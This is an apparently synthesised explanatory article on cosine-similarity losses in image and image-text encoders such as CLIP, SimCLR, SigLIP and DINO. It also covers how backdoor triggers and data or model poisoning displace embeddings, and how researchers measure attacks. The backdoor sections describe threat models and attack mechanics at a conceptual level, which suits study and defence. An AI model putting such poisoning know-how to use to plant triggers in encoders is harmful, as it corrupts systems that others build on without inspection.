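# Cosine-similarity training in vision and vision-language models, and how backdoors shift embeddings

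## What embeddings, cosine similarity and backdoors are

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's embedding. The list usually has several hundred numbers or more. Developers train many encoders so that inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption, get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how closely two directions match. The best-known system of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP combines an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

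A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. A backdoored encoder gives ordinary images much the same embeddings as before, but it maps any image with the trigger close to a target the attacker chose. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting such images, describes backdoors this way for both image-only and image-text encoders. The shift in embeddings matters because other people build on the encoder's output, usually without inspecting it.

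### Directions on a sphere

Write the encoder as a function f, so that the embedding of an image x is the vector f(x). For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction, so doubling every number in u doesn't change it.

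Since length plays no part, many systems rescale every embedding to length 1. CLIP does this to images and texts before it compares them. The rescaled embeddings all lie on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin, which is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three. On the unit sphere the inner product and the cosine are the same number, and ordinary distance follows from it:

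‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

On the unit sphere, a cosine of 1 means a distance of 0, a cosine of 0 means a distance of about 1.41, and a cosine of −1 means a distance of 2, the maximum. Ranking items by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking them by smallest distance, so "the trigger image moved closer to the target" and "its similarity to the target rose" mean the same thing.

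The identity holds only for vectors of length 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are 2 apart. This matters in practice because a classifier that works on unscaled embeddings can respond to a change in length, which does not affect cosine similarity.

### What people do with a trained encoder

After training, users often freeze the encoder, meaning that they keep its weights fixed and use only its output. They commonly use this output in three ways.

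Zero-shot classification needs a text encoder as well as an image encoder. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the photograph, which is assigned the class whose description has the highest cosine with it. The user can compute the text embeddings once and reuse them for every photograph. CLIP also divides the cosines by a temperature and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A smaller temperature makes the probabilities more lopsided but doesn't change which class ranks first. The method needs no labelled pictures of the classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, without using any of its 1.28 million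 labelled training images.

A linear probe uses labelled examples instead of text descriptions. The user runs labelled images through the frozen encoder and trains a simple classifier on the embeddings. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) uses logistic regression for this, as the CLIP researchers did. The CLIP researchers preferred a linear classifier because retraining the whole network can hide what the encoder failed to learn, and a linear classifier is too inflexible to do that. Some researchers use a slightly larger classifier, such as the network with two hidden layers that Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) trained in *BadEncoder*, an attack on ready-made encoders. Either kind of classifier learns its boundaries from the labelled data, and these may differ from the boundaries implied by the text descriptions, so an image can cross one boundary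 without crossing the other.

The third use is nearest-neighbour retrieval. A search system stores the embeddings of a collection, embeds the query and returns the stored items with the highest cosine similarity to it. The query can be a picture and the results captions, or the other way round. *CLIP-Lite* (2021), a variant of CLIP that takes fewer resources to train, reports tests of both directions on collections of captioned photographs. Retrieval between images works because the similarity of two pictures under such an encoder directly predicts how likely they are to share a label, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) found for ImageNet in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Retrieval has no class boundary, but a displaced image still corrupts the results. It turns up in searches where it does not belong, and a search that starts from it returns the target's neighbours.

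### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers. The text encoder places "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and the image encoder places a photograph of a cat at (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the inner products are the cosines:

- with "cat": 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- with "dog": 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The classifier outputs "cat". The distance identity gives the same result, since the squared distance is 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 to "cat" and 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.8 to "dog". With a temperature of 0.07, the initial value in CLIP's training, a softmax over the two scores gives "cat" a probability of about 95%.

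Now someone adds a trigger to the photograph, and a backdoored image encoder places the result at (0.28, 0.96). The scores are 0.28 for "cat" and 0.96 for "dog", so the classifier answers "dog". The text encoder, the descriptions, their embeddings and the rule for choosing a class are unchanged, so anyone who inspected only those parts would find nothing wrong.

The clean photograph's embedding is about 37 degrees from "cat", and the trigger image's is about 74. The two classes tie at 45 degrees, so a turn of just over 8 degrees would have changed the label, but this trigger turned the embedding by about 37. Either turn would count as one wrong label, so the cosines are needed to show how far the embedding moved.

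In two dimensions, an image on this quarter of the circle can become more similar to "dog" only by becoming less similar to "cat". With several hundred dimensions, it can move closer to one text while its similarity to the other barely changes. A rise in similarity to the target therefore does not by itself show that the embedding has lost the original content.

### Backdoors, triggers and how researchers score them

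*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a backdoor pattern, or trigger, as a change or insertion in an input that sets off behaviour the attacker specified. Its example is a square of white pixels. A trigger can also be an object in the scene, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in face recognition work it cites. "Trojan" is another name for much the same thing.

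The target is whatever the attacker wants trigger images to resemble: a particular image, a class, or a caption. Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers date from 2017. The attacker could add the trigger to some training images and change their labels to the target class. CLIP-style encoders have no fixed list of labels. As Carlini and Terzis point out, the attacker can only try to control where the embedding goes and hope that someone else's classifier will assign that embedding to the intended class.

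Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls. Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. In targeted poisoning, for example, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen image wrong and doesn't use a trigger.

Researchers summarise most backdoor experiments with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of trigger images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, since a backdoor that ruins ordinary performance is easy to notice. Jia and colleagues call these two aims effectiveness and utility.

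A clean model will put some trigger images in the target class anyway, so the attack success rate means little without that baseline. When Jia and colleagues tested pictures of house-number digits, classifiers built on clean encoders assigned 38% and 46% of trigger images to the target, because the target was the most common digit. Papers also define these measures differently. Jia and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the classifier built on a clean encoder, and "backdoored accuracy" for the one built on a backdoored encoder. In their targeted-poisoning tests, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and used "attack success rate" for the share that got one chosen picture wrong, so that rate is not comparable with a percentage of trigger images.

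People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an already trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't change the model but searches for a weakness left by ordinary training. With a backdoor, the attacker interferes before or during training, or edits the weights afterwards, and the trigger works because of that interference. The number of images affected doesn't distinguish the two, since attackers can also optimise one adversarial alteration to work on many inputs. The trigger's appearance doesn't distinguish them either, since Chen and colleagues describe an attack called BadCLIP that uses adversarial noise as its trigger. A useful check is to put the same mark on the same images and run them through a comparable clean encoder. If the embeddings move as far as they did in the suspect encoder, the mark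 is exploiting a weakness left by ordinary training.

### Two attackers

Researchers have mostly studied attackers who use either data poisoning or model poisoning, a distinction made in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) classifies earlier attacks on visual encoders in much the same way.

One kind of attacker can only add examples to the training data, and does not control the training or what users later build. This is plausible when developers collect hundreds of millions of images from the open web and nobody looks at them before training. The attacker is limited mainly by how many examples they can poison. Carlini and Terzis estimated that, at the poisoning rates required by earlier attacks on labelled datasets, an attacker would have to alter about a million images in CLIP's training set. They judged this unrealistic and studied attackers who alter 100 to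 10,000 times fewer images.

The other attacker supplies the encoder. Jia and colleagues describe both a provider who trains an encoder and plants a backdoor before sharing it, and a third party who modifies someone else's clean encoder and republishes it. Either one can choose the training objective and adjust the weights until the backdoor works. In their account, the supplier has no access to the users' own labelled data. They also state that the attack depends on users taking an encoder from an untrustworthy source.

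A single backdoored encoder can affect many applications, but a classifier built on it can make the error the attacker planned only if its classes include the attacker's target. In the attack by Jia and colleagues, the attacker chooses particular tasks and target classes in advance. If the trigger pulls images towards "stop sign" but the user is sorting flowers, the classifier has no such class to predict. The trigger still shifts the embeddings, which may cause other errors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, therefore slightly overstates the effect on classifiers when it describes the backdoor as spreading to all downstream tasks.

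### What different kinds of evidence can establish

An attacker who supplies the model can write the shift in embeddings directly into the training objective, while one who only contributes data has to rely on the developer's training to produce it. Experiments on one type of attacker therefore cannot replace experiments on the other.

A successful attack by a supplier proves that an encoder can displace the embeddings of inputs with the trigger and stay accurate on clean ones. It does not show that ordinary training on a few bad examples would produce such an encoder. Poisoning experiments test this by training one model on clean data and another on data with trigger examples, keeping everything else the same. A difference between the models is good evidence of the poison's effect at that dataset size and with that training method. Applying the result to much larger models requires extrapolation,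 partly because the experiments need so much computing. Carlini and Terzis put the processor time for testing three poisoning rates at about 10,000 hours.

Researchers can use mathematics to explain why a backdoor shifts embeddings. They start from a training loss and some assumptions about the data, then derive where the embeddings will end up. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions, which usually describe something much simpler than a real network.

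Measuring embeddings can show how far images with the trigger moved, and whether they mix with ordinary images of the target class or form a separate cluster nearby. A wrong label is only indirect evidence that they moved. These measurements don't prove that the displacement caused a particular error. Proving that requires changing the embedding and checking whether the error goes away, which some tests of defences come close to doing. But those tests mainly establish whether a defence works against the attacks the researchers tried, and an attacker who knows the defence may do better.

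All of this can happen in a laboratory even if no backdoors exist outside it. Only studies of real datasets and released models provide evidence of how often backdoors occur, and intent is hard to establish in those studies. A mark that appears with one class in scraped data may be an attack or a photographer's watermark.

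## How training losses use cosine similarity

Developers train an encoder by choosing a loss, a number that gets lower as the embeddings approach the arrangement they want, and adjusting the network's weights in many small steps to reduce it. In CLIP and many image-only encoders, the loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosine similarities. The loss formula determines which similarities rise, which fall, and how strongly each training example affects the weights.

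### InfoNCE in SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a method that trains an image encoder without labels. Each training step takes a batch of N photographs and makes two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two views of one photograph form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives.

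For a view i whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/T) ]

Here z_i is the vector for view i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every view in the batch except i. The fraction is a softmax, which CLIP also uses in zero-shot classification. It exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probability of picking the right partner for view i from all the other views. The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. SimCLR averages this loss over all positive pairs, counting each pair in both orders.

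Researchers usually call losses of this form InfoNCE. The SimCLR researchers call theirs NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy. Large batches matter because they supply the negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each pair 16,382 of them. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a loss of similar form from supervised learning, which gives the softmax form another justification.

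### The projection head

In SimCLR, the encoder produces a vector h, and a small network called the projection head turns h into the vector z in this formula. The loss compares the z vectors. After training, developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder, so users get h as the embedding rather than z.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that linear classifiers did more than 10 points better on h than on z. Their explanation is that training makes z ignore whatever differs between two views, including information that a later task may need. They tested this by adding random rotations during training and then trying to predict the rotation from each vector. The predictions were right 67.6% of the time using h and 25.6% using z, where guessing would give 25%. The best design of the head is still a research topic, but *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection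 Head* (2024) found no compelling evidence that nonlinear heads are redundant.

Training applies the loss to the head's output z, while users see its input h. Two images can have almost the same z but different h vectors, because the head can discard the difference. If a backdoor attack brings trigger images close to a target in z, their closeness in h still has to be measured separately.

### CLIP's image-text version

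CLIP applies the same idea to photographs and captions. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs and let u_i be the embedding of image i and v_i the embedding of its caption, both rescaled to length 1. Training computes the cosine of every image with every caption, which gives a table of N × N scores with the correct pairs on the diagonal. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(u_i · v_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j/T) ) + log( exp(u_i · v_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v_i/T) ) ]

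The first logarithm measures how well the model matches image i to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it matches that caption to its image. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally.

Unlike SimCLR, CLIP has only a linear projection between each network and the shared space, and it keeps this projection after training. Zero-shot classification therefore uses the same cosine similarity that the loss trained. CLIP also learns its temperature along with the other weights, starting from 0.07. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that a limit kept the temperature from falling below 0.01 and that each batch held 32,768 pairs.

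The formula treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for image i. In a batch of that size, several captions may fit a photo of a dog on a beach equally well, and the loss pushes the image away from all but one of them. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. The assumption works because most captions in a random batch are unrelated to a given image.

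### The gradient for one image

The gradient shows how one training step moves an embedding. Take the part of CLIP's loss in which image i picks its caption, and write the logarithm of the fraction as a difference:

L_i = −(u_i · v_i)/T + log Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j/T)

Now differentiate with respect to u_i. The first term gives −v_i/T. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, so the second term gives (1/T) Σ_j p_ij v_j, where

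p_ij = exp(u_i · v_j/T) / Σ_k exp(u_i · v_k/T)

is the softmax weight of caption j for image i. Together,

∇L_i = −(1/T)(v_i − Σ_j p_ij v_j)

Training steps go against the gradient. They move u_i towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. That average includes the image's own caption, and separating it out makes the two forces easier to see:

−∇L_i = (1/T) [ (1 − p_ii) v_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_ij v_j ]

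The image's own caption pulls with strength (1 − p_ii)/T, and each other caption pushes with strength p_ij/T. The weights p_ij add up to 1 across the captions, so the strengths of the pushes add up to the strength of the pull. Most of the push comes from the wrong captions that are most similar to the image. The other half of CLIP's loss, which matches each caption to an image, adds a term of the same form, with weights computed by comparing the images for each caption.

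This gradient treats u_i as free to move anywhere, but u_i has length 1. The network actually produces a raw vector h_i, and u_i = h_i/‖h_i‖. Applying the chain rule, with g standing for ∇L_i, gives

∇L_i with respect to h_i = (1/‖h_i‖) (g − (g · u_i) u_i)

The subtraction removes the part of g that points along u_i, which would only change the vector's length and so wouldn't affect any cosine. The remaining part is at right angles to the vector and turns it. For a caption at cosine 0.3 with the image, the part of v_i at right angles to u_i has length √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, so nearly all of the caption's contribution to the gradient remains. Because of the factor 1/‖h_i‖, the same gradient turns a long raw vector less than a short one.

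A training step changes the network's weights, which all images share. A step that changes the direction of one image's embedding therefore also turns the embeddings of other images that the network processes similarly.

### A worked example and the role of temperature

Suppose a batch has three captions and T = 0.07. In one case, the image fits its own caption reasonably well. In the other, its own caption is a poor match and another image's caption is closer.

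| | Matched pair | Mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with own caption | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cosines with other captions | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Softmax weight of own caption | 0.897 | 0.052 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 2.97 |
| Strength of pull towards own caption | 1.5 | 13.5 |

For the matched pair, dividing the gap of 0.2 by the temperature of 0.07 gives 2.86. Each wrong caption then counts e^(−2.86) = 0.057 times as much as the right one, and the loss is log(1 + 0.057 + 0.057) = 0.11. For the mismatched pair, the closest wrong caption scores 0.2 higher than the right one, so it counts e^(2.86) = 17.4 times as much, and the loss is log(1 + 17.4 + 1) = 2.97.

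The mismatched pair produces a gradient about nine times as large. Pairs that the encoder already fits contribute little to each training step, so a few that fit badly can influence the encoder more than their share of the dataset suggests. This influence lasts only until the encoder learns to fit them.

Temperature produces most of this difference. With T = 1 and the same cosines, the losses would be 0.97 and 1.17, and the mismatched pair would pull only about 11% harder. A low temperature also means that a small gap in cosine is enough when there are many negatives. In a batch of CLIP's size, suppose an image has cosine 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the 32,767 others. At T = 0.07 the loss is about 7.5, because the wrong captions together outweigh the right one. At T = 0.01 it is below 0.0001. Training can therefore reach a very low loss without bringing matched images and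 captions close to a cosine of 1, which affects whether the scores are meaningful afterwards.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues measured how temperature affects the quality of SimCLR's embeddings by training linear classifiers on encoders that had used different temperatures and testing them on ImageNet. Accuracy was 59.7% at T = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. They also removed the normalisation, so that the loss used plain inner products. A network can then lower the loss by making all its vectors longer, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. These encoders picked the right partner in training about 92% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the normalised encoder at T = 0.1, but classifiers built on them reached only about 57% on ImageNet.

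### The pairwise sigmoid loss

In the softmax, the score for one caption affects the weight of every other caption in the batch. SigLIP, the method of Zhai and colleagues, removes this dependence by turning each combination of image and caption into a separate yes-or-no classification:

L = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−y_ij (t u_i · v_j + b)))

The label y_ij is 1 when image i and caption j belong together and −1 otherwise. The learned parameter t corresponds to 1/T, and the learned bias b shifts all the scores. The signs here follow Zhai and colleagues' pseudocode, and *BiCLIP* (2026) writes the score the same way. The printed formula in Zhai and colleagues' paper gives b the opposite sign, which doesn't fit their reported starting value of −10 for b.

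The bias keeps the many wrong combinations from dominating the loss at the start of training. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones, and most cosines are likely to be near 0 at first. Without a bias, every combination would then have a loss of 0.69, so the wrong captions would contribute about 22,700 per image and the right one 0.69. With b = −10, the right caption contributes 10 and the wrong ones together contribute about 1.5. Training can therefore begin by pulling matching pairs together instead of correcting the imbalance.

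The sigmoid loss also differs from the softmax loss in how strongly it pulls a matched pair together. The strength is t(1 − σ(s)), where s = t u_i · v_i + b is the pair's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the starting values, t = 10 and b = −10, a pair at cosine 0.3 has a score of −7 and a pair at 0.1 has a score of −9, so the loss pulls both with more than 99.9% of full strength. The strengths differed ninefold in the softmax example because that loss compares each caption with the other captions, which the sigmoid loss does not do.

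Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss clearly beat the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000 and that the gap closed as batches grew. They trained one model with batches of a million pairs but saw little benefit beyond about 32,000. The sigmoid loss also needs less memory, so they could fit 4,096 pairs on four of Google's TPU chips, compared with 2,048 for CLIP's softmax loss.

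Chen, Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found the opposite with SimCLR, where accuracy was 51.6% with a logistic loss and 63.9% with InfoNCE. They thought the softmax in InfoNCE did better because it gives more weight to negatives that are hard to tell from the correct match. Their logistic loss had no bias term, and they tested it on pairs of images instead of images with captions, so the two findings are compatible. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

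### Losses without negative pairs

Some methods only pull positive pairs together. An encoder can minimize their loss by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, avoid it in a method known as BYOL by using two networks that play different roles. The online network receives one view of a photograph and the target network receives another. A small extra network, the predictor, tries to turn the online network's output into the target network's output. Writing p for the prediction and z for the target output, the loss is the squared distance between the two after rescaling them to length 1:

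L = ‖p/‖p‖ − z/‖z‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, z)

The optimiser updates only the online network and its predictor. The target network's weights are a slowly changing moving average of the online network's. After training, users keep only the online encoder. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same kind of network.

BYOL avoids collapse, but the reason is less clear. Grill and colleagues began by training a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The random network's embeddings gave 1.4% accuracy, but those of the network trained to predict them gave 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this improvement. Another suggestion was that batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over the whole batch, let other images act as hidden negatives. Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL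 works even without batch statistics*, replaced batch normalisation with a step that doesn't mix images and still got 73.9% accuracy, so BYOL doesn't need hidden negatives of this kind.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, simplified the design further. Their method, SimSiam, uses one encoder for both views and has no moving average. With z₁ and z₂ as the outputs for two views and p₁ and p₂ as the predictions made from them, the loss is

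L = −½ cos(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) − ½ cos(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

"Stopgrad" means that training treats that vector as a constant and adjusts only the other side of the comparison. When Chen and He removed only this operation, the loss quickly reached −1, its minimum, and the spread of the outputs fell to zero. A linear classifier on the resulting encoder scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, compared with 67.7% when the operation was in place. Removing the predictor also cut accuracy to 0.1%. A low loss is therefore little evidence that an encoder of this type works unless someone also checks how its embeddings spread out.

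Badly matched pairs affect the cosine losses in BYOL and SimSiam differently from InfoNCE. The gradient of −cos(p, z) with respect to p has length sin θ/‖p‖, where θ is the angle between the vectors. If the vectors have equal length, the gradient for a pair at cosine 0.1 is only about 4% larger than for a pair at 0.3. In the three-caption example with InfoNCE at T = 0.07, the difference was ninefold. An attack that adds badly matched pairs to CLIP's training data may therefore behave differently when the developer uses BYOL or SimSiam.

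### Matching distributions in DINO

DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, also trains one network to agree with a moving average of itself. The network in training is the student and the average is the teacher. The difference from BYOL lies in what they compare. Each network ends in K output scores, and a softmax turns these into K probabilities. DINO minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

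L = −Σ_k P_teacher(x)_k log P_student(x′)_k

Here x and x′ are two views of one image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student learns to predict from a small crop the distribution that the teacher outputs for a crop covering most of the image.

This method could collapse by putting all the probability on one output or by spreading it equally across all outputs. DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops any one output from dominating but makes the equal distribution more likely. It also gives the teacher a lower temperature than the student (at most 0.07, compared with 0.1), which concentrates the probabilities. Caron and colleagues found that the two adjustments balance each other.

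DINO still uses cosines indirectly. Just before the final layer, it rescales its vector to length 1, so each of the K scores depends on the cosine between that vector and a learned direction. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) interprets these directions as the centres of clusters on the sphere. The loss compares how two views relate to the K centres and never computes the cosine between the views themselves. The embeddings nevertheless work well for nearest-neighbour classification, with 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The methods are also similar enough that Chen and He could replace the cosine in SimSiam with a cross-entropy over softmax outputs and still avoid collapse.

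### Losses in current encoders

Training on the similarity of images and captions is still standard. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which extends an image-text encoder to video and sound, describes contrastive training with two encoders as the dominant approach to general-purpose visual embeddings. MetaCLIP, one of the encoders compared in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), still uses CLIP's symmetric loss. SigLIP 2 uses the pairwise sigmoid loss, according to *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), a study of recognising the same person across cameras. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) uses both generations of SigLIP and the image-only DINOv2 as baselines for robot control.

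DINOv2 and its successor WebSSL combine DINO's loss with two additions. One trains the network to predict hidden patches of the image. The other, called KoLeo, spreads embeddings apart. Some recent encoders merge the image-text and image-only approaches. *TIPSv2* (2026) simply adds the losses together:

L = L_CLIP + L_DINO + L_iBOT

The last term is the one that predicts hidden patches.

Other encoders don't train on the similarity of pairs. The captioning methods Cap and CapPa, also in the *Unbundling* comparison, train an image encoder by having a second network predict the caption from the encoder's output. *EA-Swin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, describes V-JEPA 2 as a model that learns by prediction from more than a million hours of video. An argument about contrastive losses therefore applies directly to MetaCLIP, with changes to SigLIP 2, to only part of TIPSv2's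 training, and not to Cap.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what InfoNCE does to a whole set of embeddings. They define two quantities for an encoder f whose outputs have length 1. The first is alignment, the average distance between the members of a positive pair (x, y), raised to a chosen power α:

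L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, with α > 0

With α = 2 this is the average of 2 − 2 cos(f(x), f(y)), so raising the cosine of positive pairs lowers it. The second quantity is uniformity, which compares inputs x and y drawn independently from the data:

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), with t > 0

Lower values mean a more even spread. When every input gets the same vector, L_uniform is 0, its highest value. The exponential in Wang and Isola's loss matters because an encoder could minimize the average cosine by placing half of all images at one point and half at the opposite point. With t = 2, that arrangement has an L_uniform of about −0.69, while embeddings at right angles to one another have an L_uniform of about −4.

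Their theorem concerns InfoNCE as the number of negatives M grows without limit. After subtracting log M, which would otherwise make the loss infinite, they prove that

L − log M → −(1/T) E[f(x) · f(y)] + E_x [ log E_{x⁻} exp(f(x⁻) · f(x)/T) ]

In the first term, x and y are a positive pair. An encoder minimises this term exactly when it gives both members of every pair the same embedding. In the second term, x⁻ is another input chosen at random. If an encoder can spread the data's embeddings perfectly evenly over the sphere, only such encoders minimise this term. With M negatives, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, so using a hundred times as many negatives cuts the bound on the gap to a tenth.

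The theorem describes an ideal that real training can't reach. With a finite dataset, perfect alignment puts all views of an image at a single point, and a finite number of points can't cover the sphere evenly. The theorem also assumes one encoder and pairs whose order doesn't matter, which fits SimCLR but not CLIP, where each pair consists of an image and a text.

Wang and Isola tested whether the two quantities matter in practice by training 306 encoders on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs. They varied the temperature, batch size, embedding size and other settings, and used different mixtures of InfoNCE, L_align and L_uniform as the loss. They measured alignment, uniformity and classification accuracy on held-out images. The most accurate encoders had low values of both quantities. Among 150 encoders with the same embedding size and batch size, the best one trained only on L_align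 and L_uniform reached 81.15% accuracy, and the best one trained only on InfoNCE reached 80.46%.

A correlation across encoders could have other causes, so Wang and Isola also took one encoder, trained at a poor temperature of 2.5, and continued training it directly on L_align and L_uniform. Optimising only one of them made the other worse and lowered accuracy, while optimising both raised accuracy. This is good evidence that both contribute to performance on such images, though it comes from a single starting encoder. On two sentence classification tasks, however, encoders trained only on L_align and L_uniform scored about 3 to 4 points below those trained on InfoNCE, even though the paper's abstract describes direct optimisation as comparable or better.

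### Any shared feature can lower the loss

All these losses are computed from the network's outputs, with no term for which features of the image produced them. InfoNCE falls when a change in the weights makes an image more similar to its partner relative to the negatives, whether the network has learned to respond to the dog in the photograph or to the photograph's tint.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues encountered this problem while developing SimCLR. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours. They showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell which crops belong together, and suspected that networks were using this shortcut. When they increased the strength of the random colour changes from an eighth of the standard setting to the full setting, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly reduced the accuracy of networks trained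 on labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%, so stronger colour changes don't help every kind of training. These results fit the shortcut explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because nobody inspected the networks for a colour detector.

Augmentation blocks a shortcut only when it alters the feature the shortcut relies on. If both views of a photograph keep the same logo in the corner, the logo helps to match them. In image-text training, anything visible that predicts the caption's words can raise the cosine similarity between an image and its caption. A small mark that repeatedly appears with the same caption word meets this condition, just as the object named by that word does.

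## What a cosine score shows when models are evaluated

Developers also use cosine similarity to evaluate encoders after training. Most standard tests depend only on which of several cosines is highest. Other uses treat a single cosine as a measure of quality, which is riskier because typical scores vary with the encoder and the kind of input.

### Tests that depend on ranking

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that zero-shot classification gets right. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) measured it on four image collections in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They also reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among its five best matches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes each training step as a small classification test in which every caption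 in the batch is a class.

Retrieval tests measure recall at K, the share of queries for which the correct item is among the K most similar ones. Mager and colleagues used K = 1, 5 and 10 on COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each, using only the first caption for each photograph. An equally good caption written for another photograph counts as wrong, so recall can understate how well an encoder works.

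Nearest-neighbour tests need only images. In classification, an image takes its label from the most similar labelled images. For retrieval, researchers often report mean average precision, which is higher when correct items appear near the top of the list. If a query has two correct matches, in first and third place, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. Researchers then report the mean of this value over all queries.

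Adding 0.1 to every cosine would leave all these results unchanged, since the order would be the same.

### CLIPScore and data filtering

CLIPScore rates how well a caption fits an image without needing a human-written caption for comparison. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it for a caption embedding c and an image embedding v as

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

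*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment* (2025), a paper on the uncertainty of these scores, notes that the formula allows values from 0 to 2.5. In practice, Hessel and colleagues saw cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 and no negative ones. They chose the factor 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1, and they warn that it suits only the version of CLIP they used, ViT-B/32.

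CLIPScore matches human judgement fairly well when captions describe what is visible. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best earlier measure, which compared captions with human-written ones, reached 50.1. Hessel and colleagues also collected 250 personal photographs that had never been online, so CLIP could not have memorised them. Each photograph had two machine-written captions, and CLIPScore was higher for the one most people preferred in 86% of cases. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the majority preference in 72%.

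CLIPScore does much worse when a good caption contains information that the picture does not. For photographs from the *New York Times*, it matched people's choice between two captions only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption's wording with that of the published caption. For a photograph of a Manhattan home that was part of a charity tour, people preferred the caption that named the charity, but a caption about a dining room scored higher on CLIPScore.

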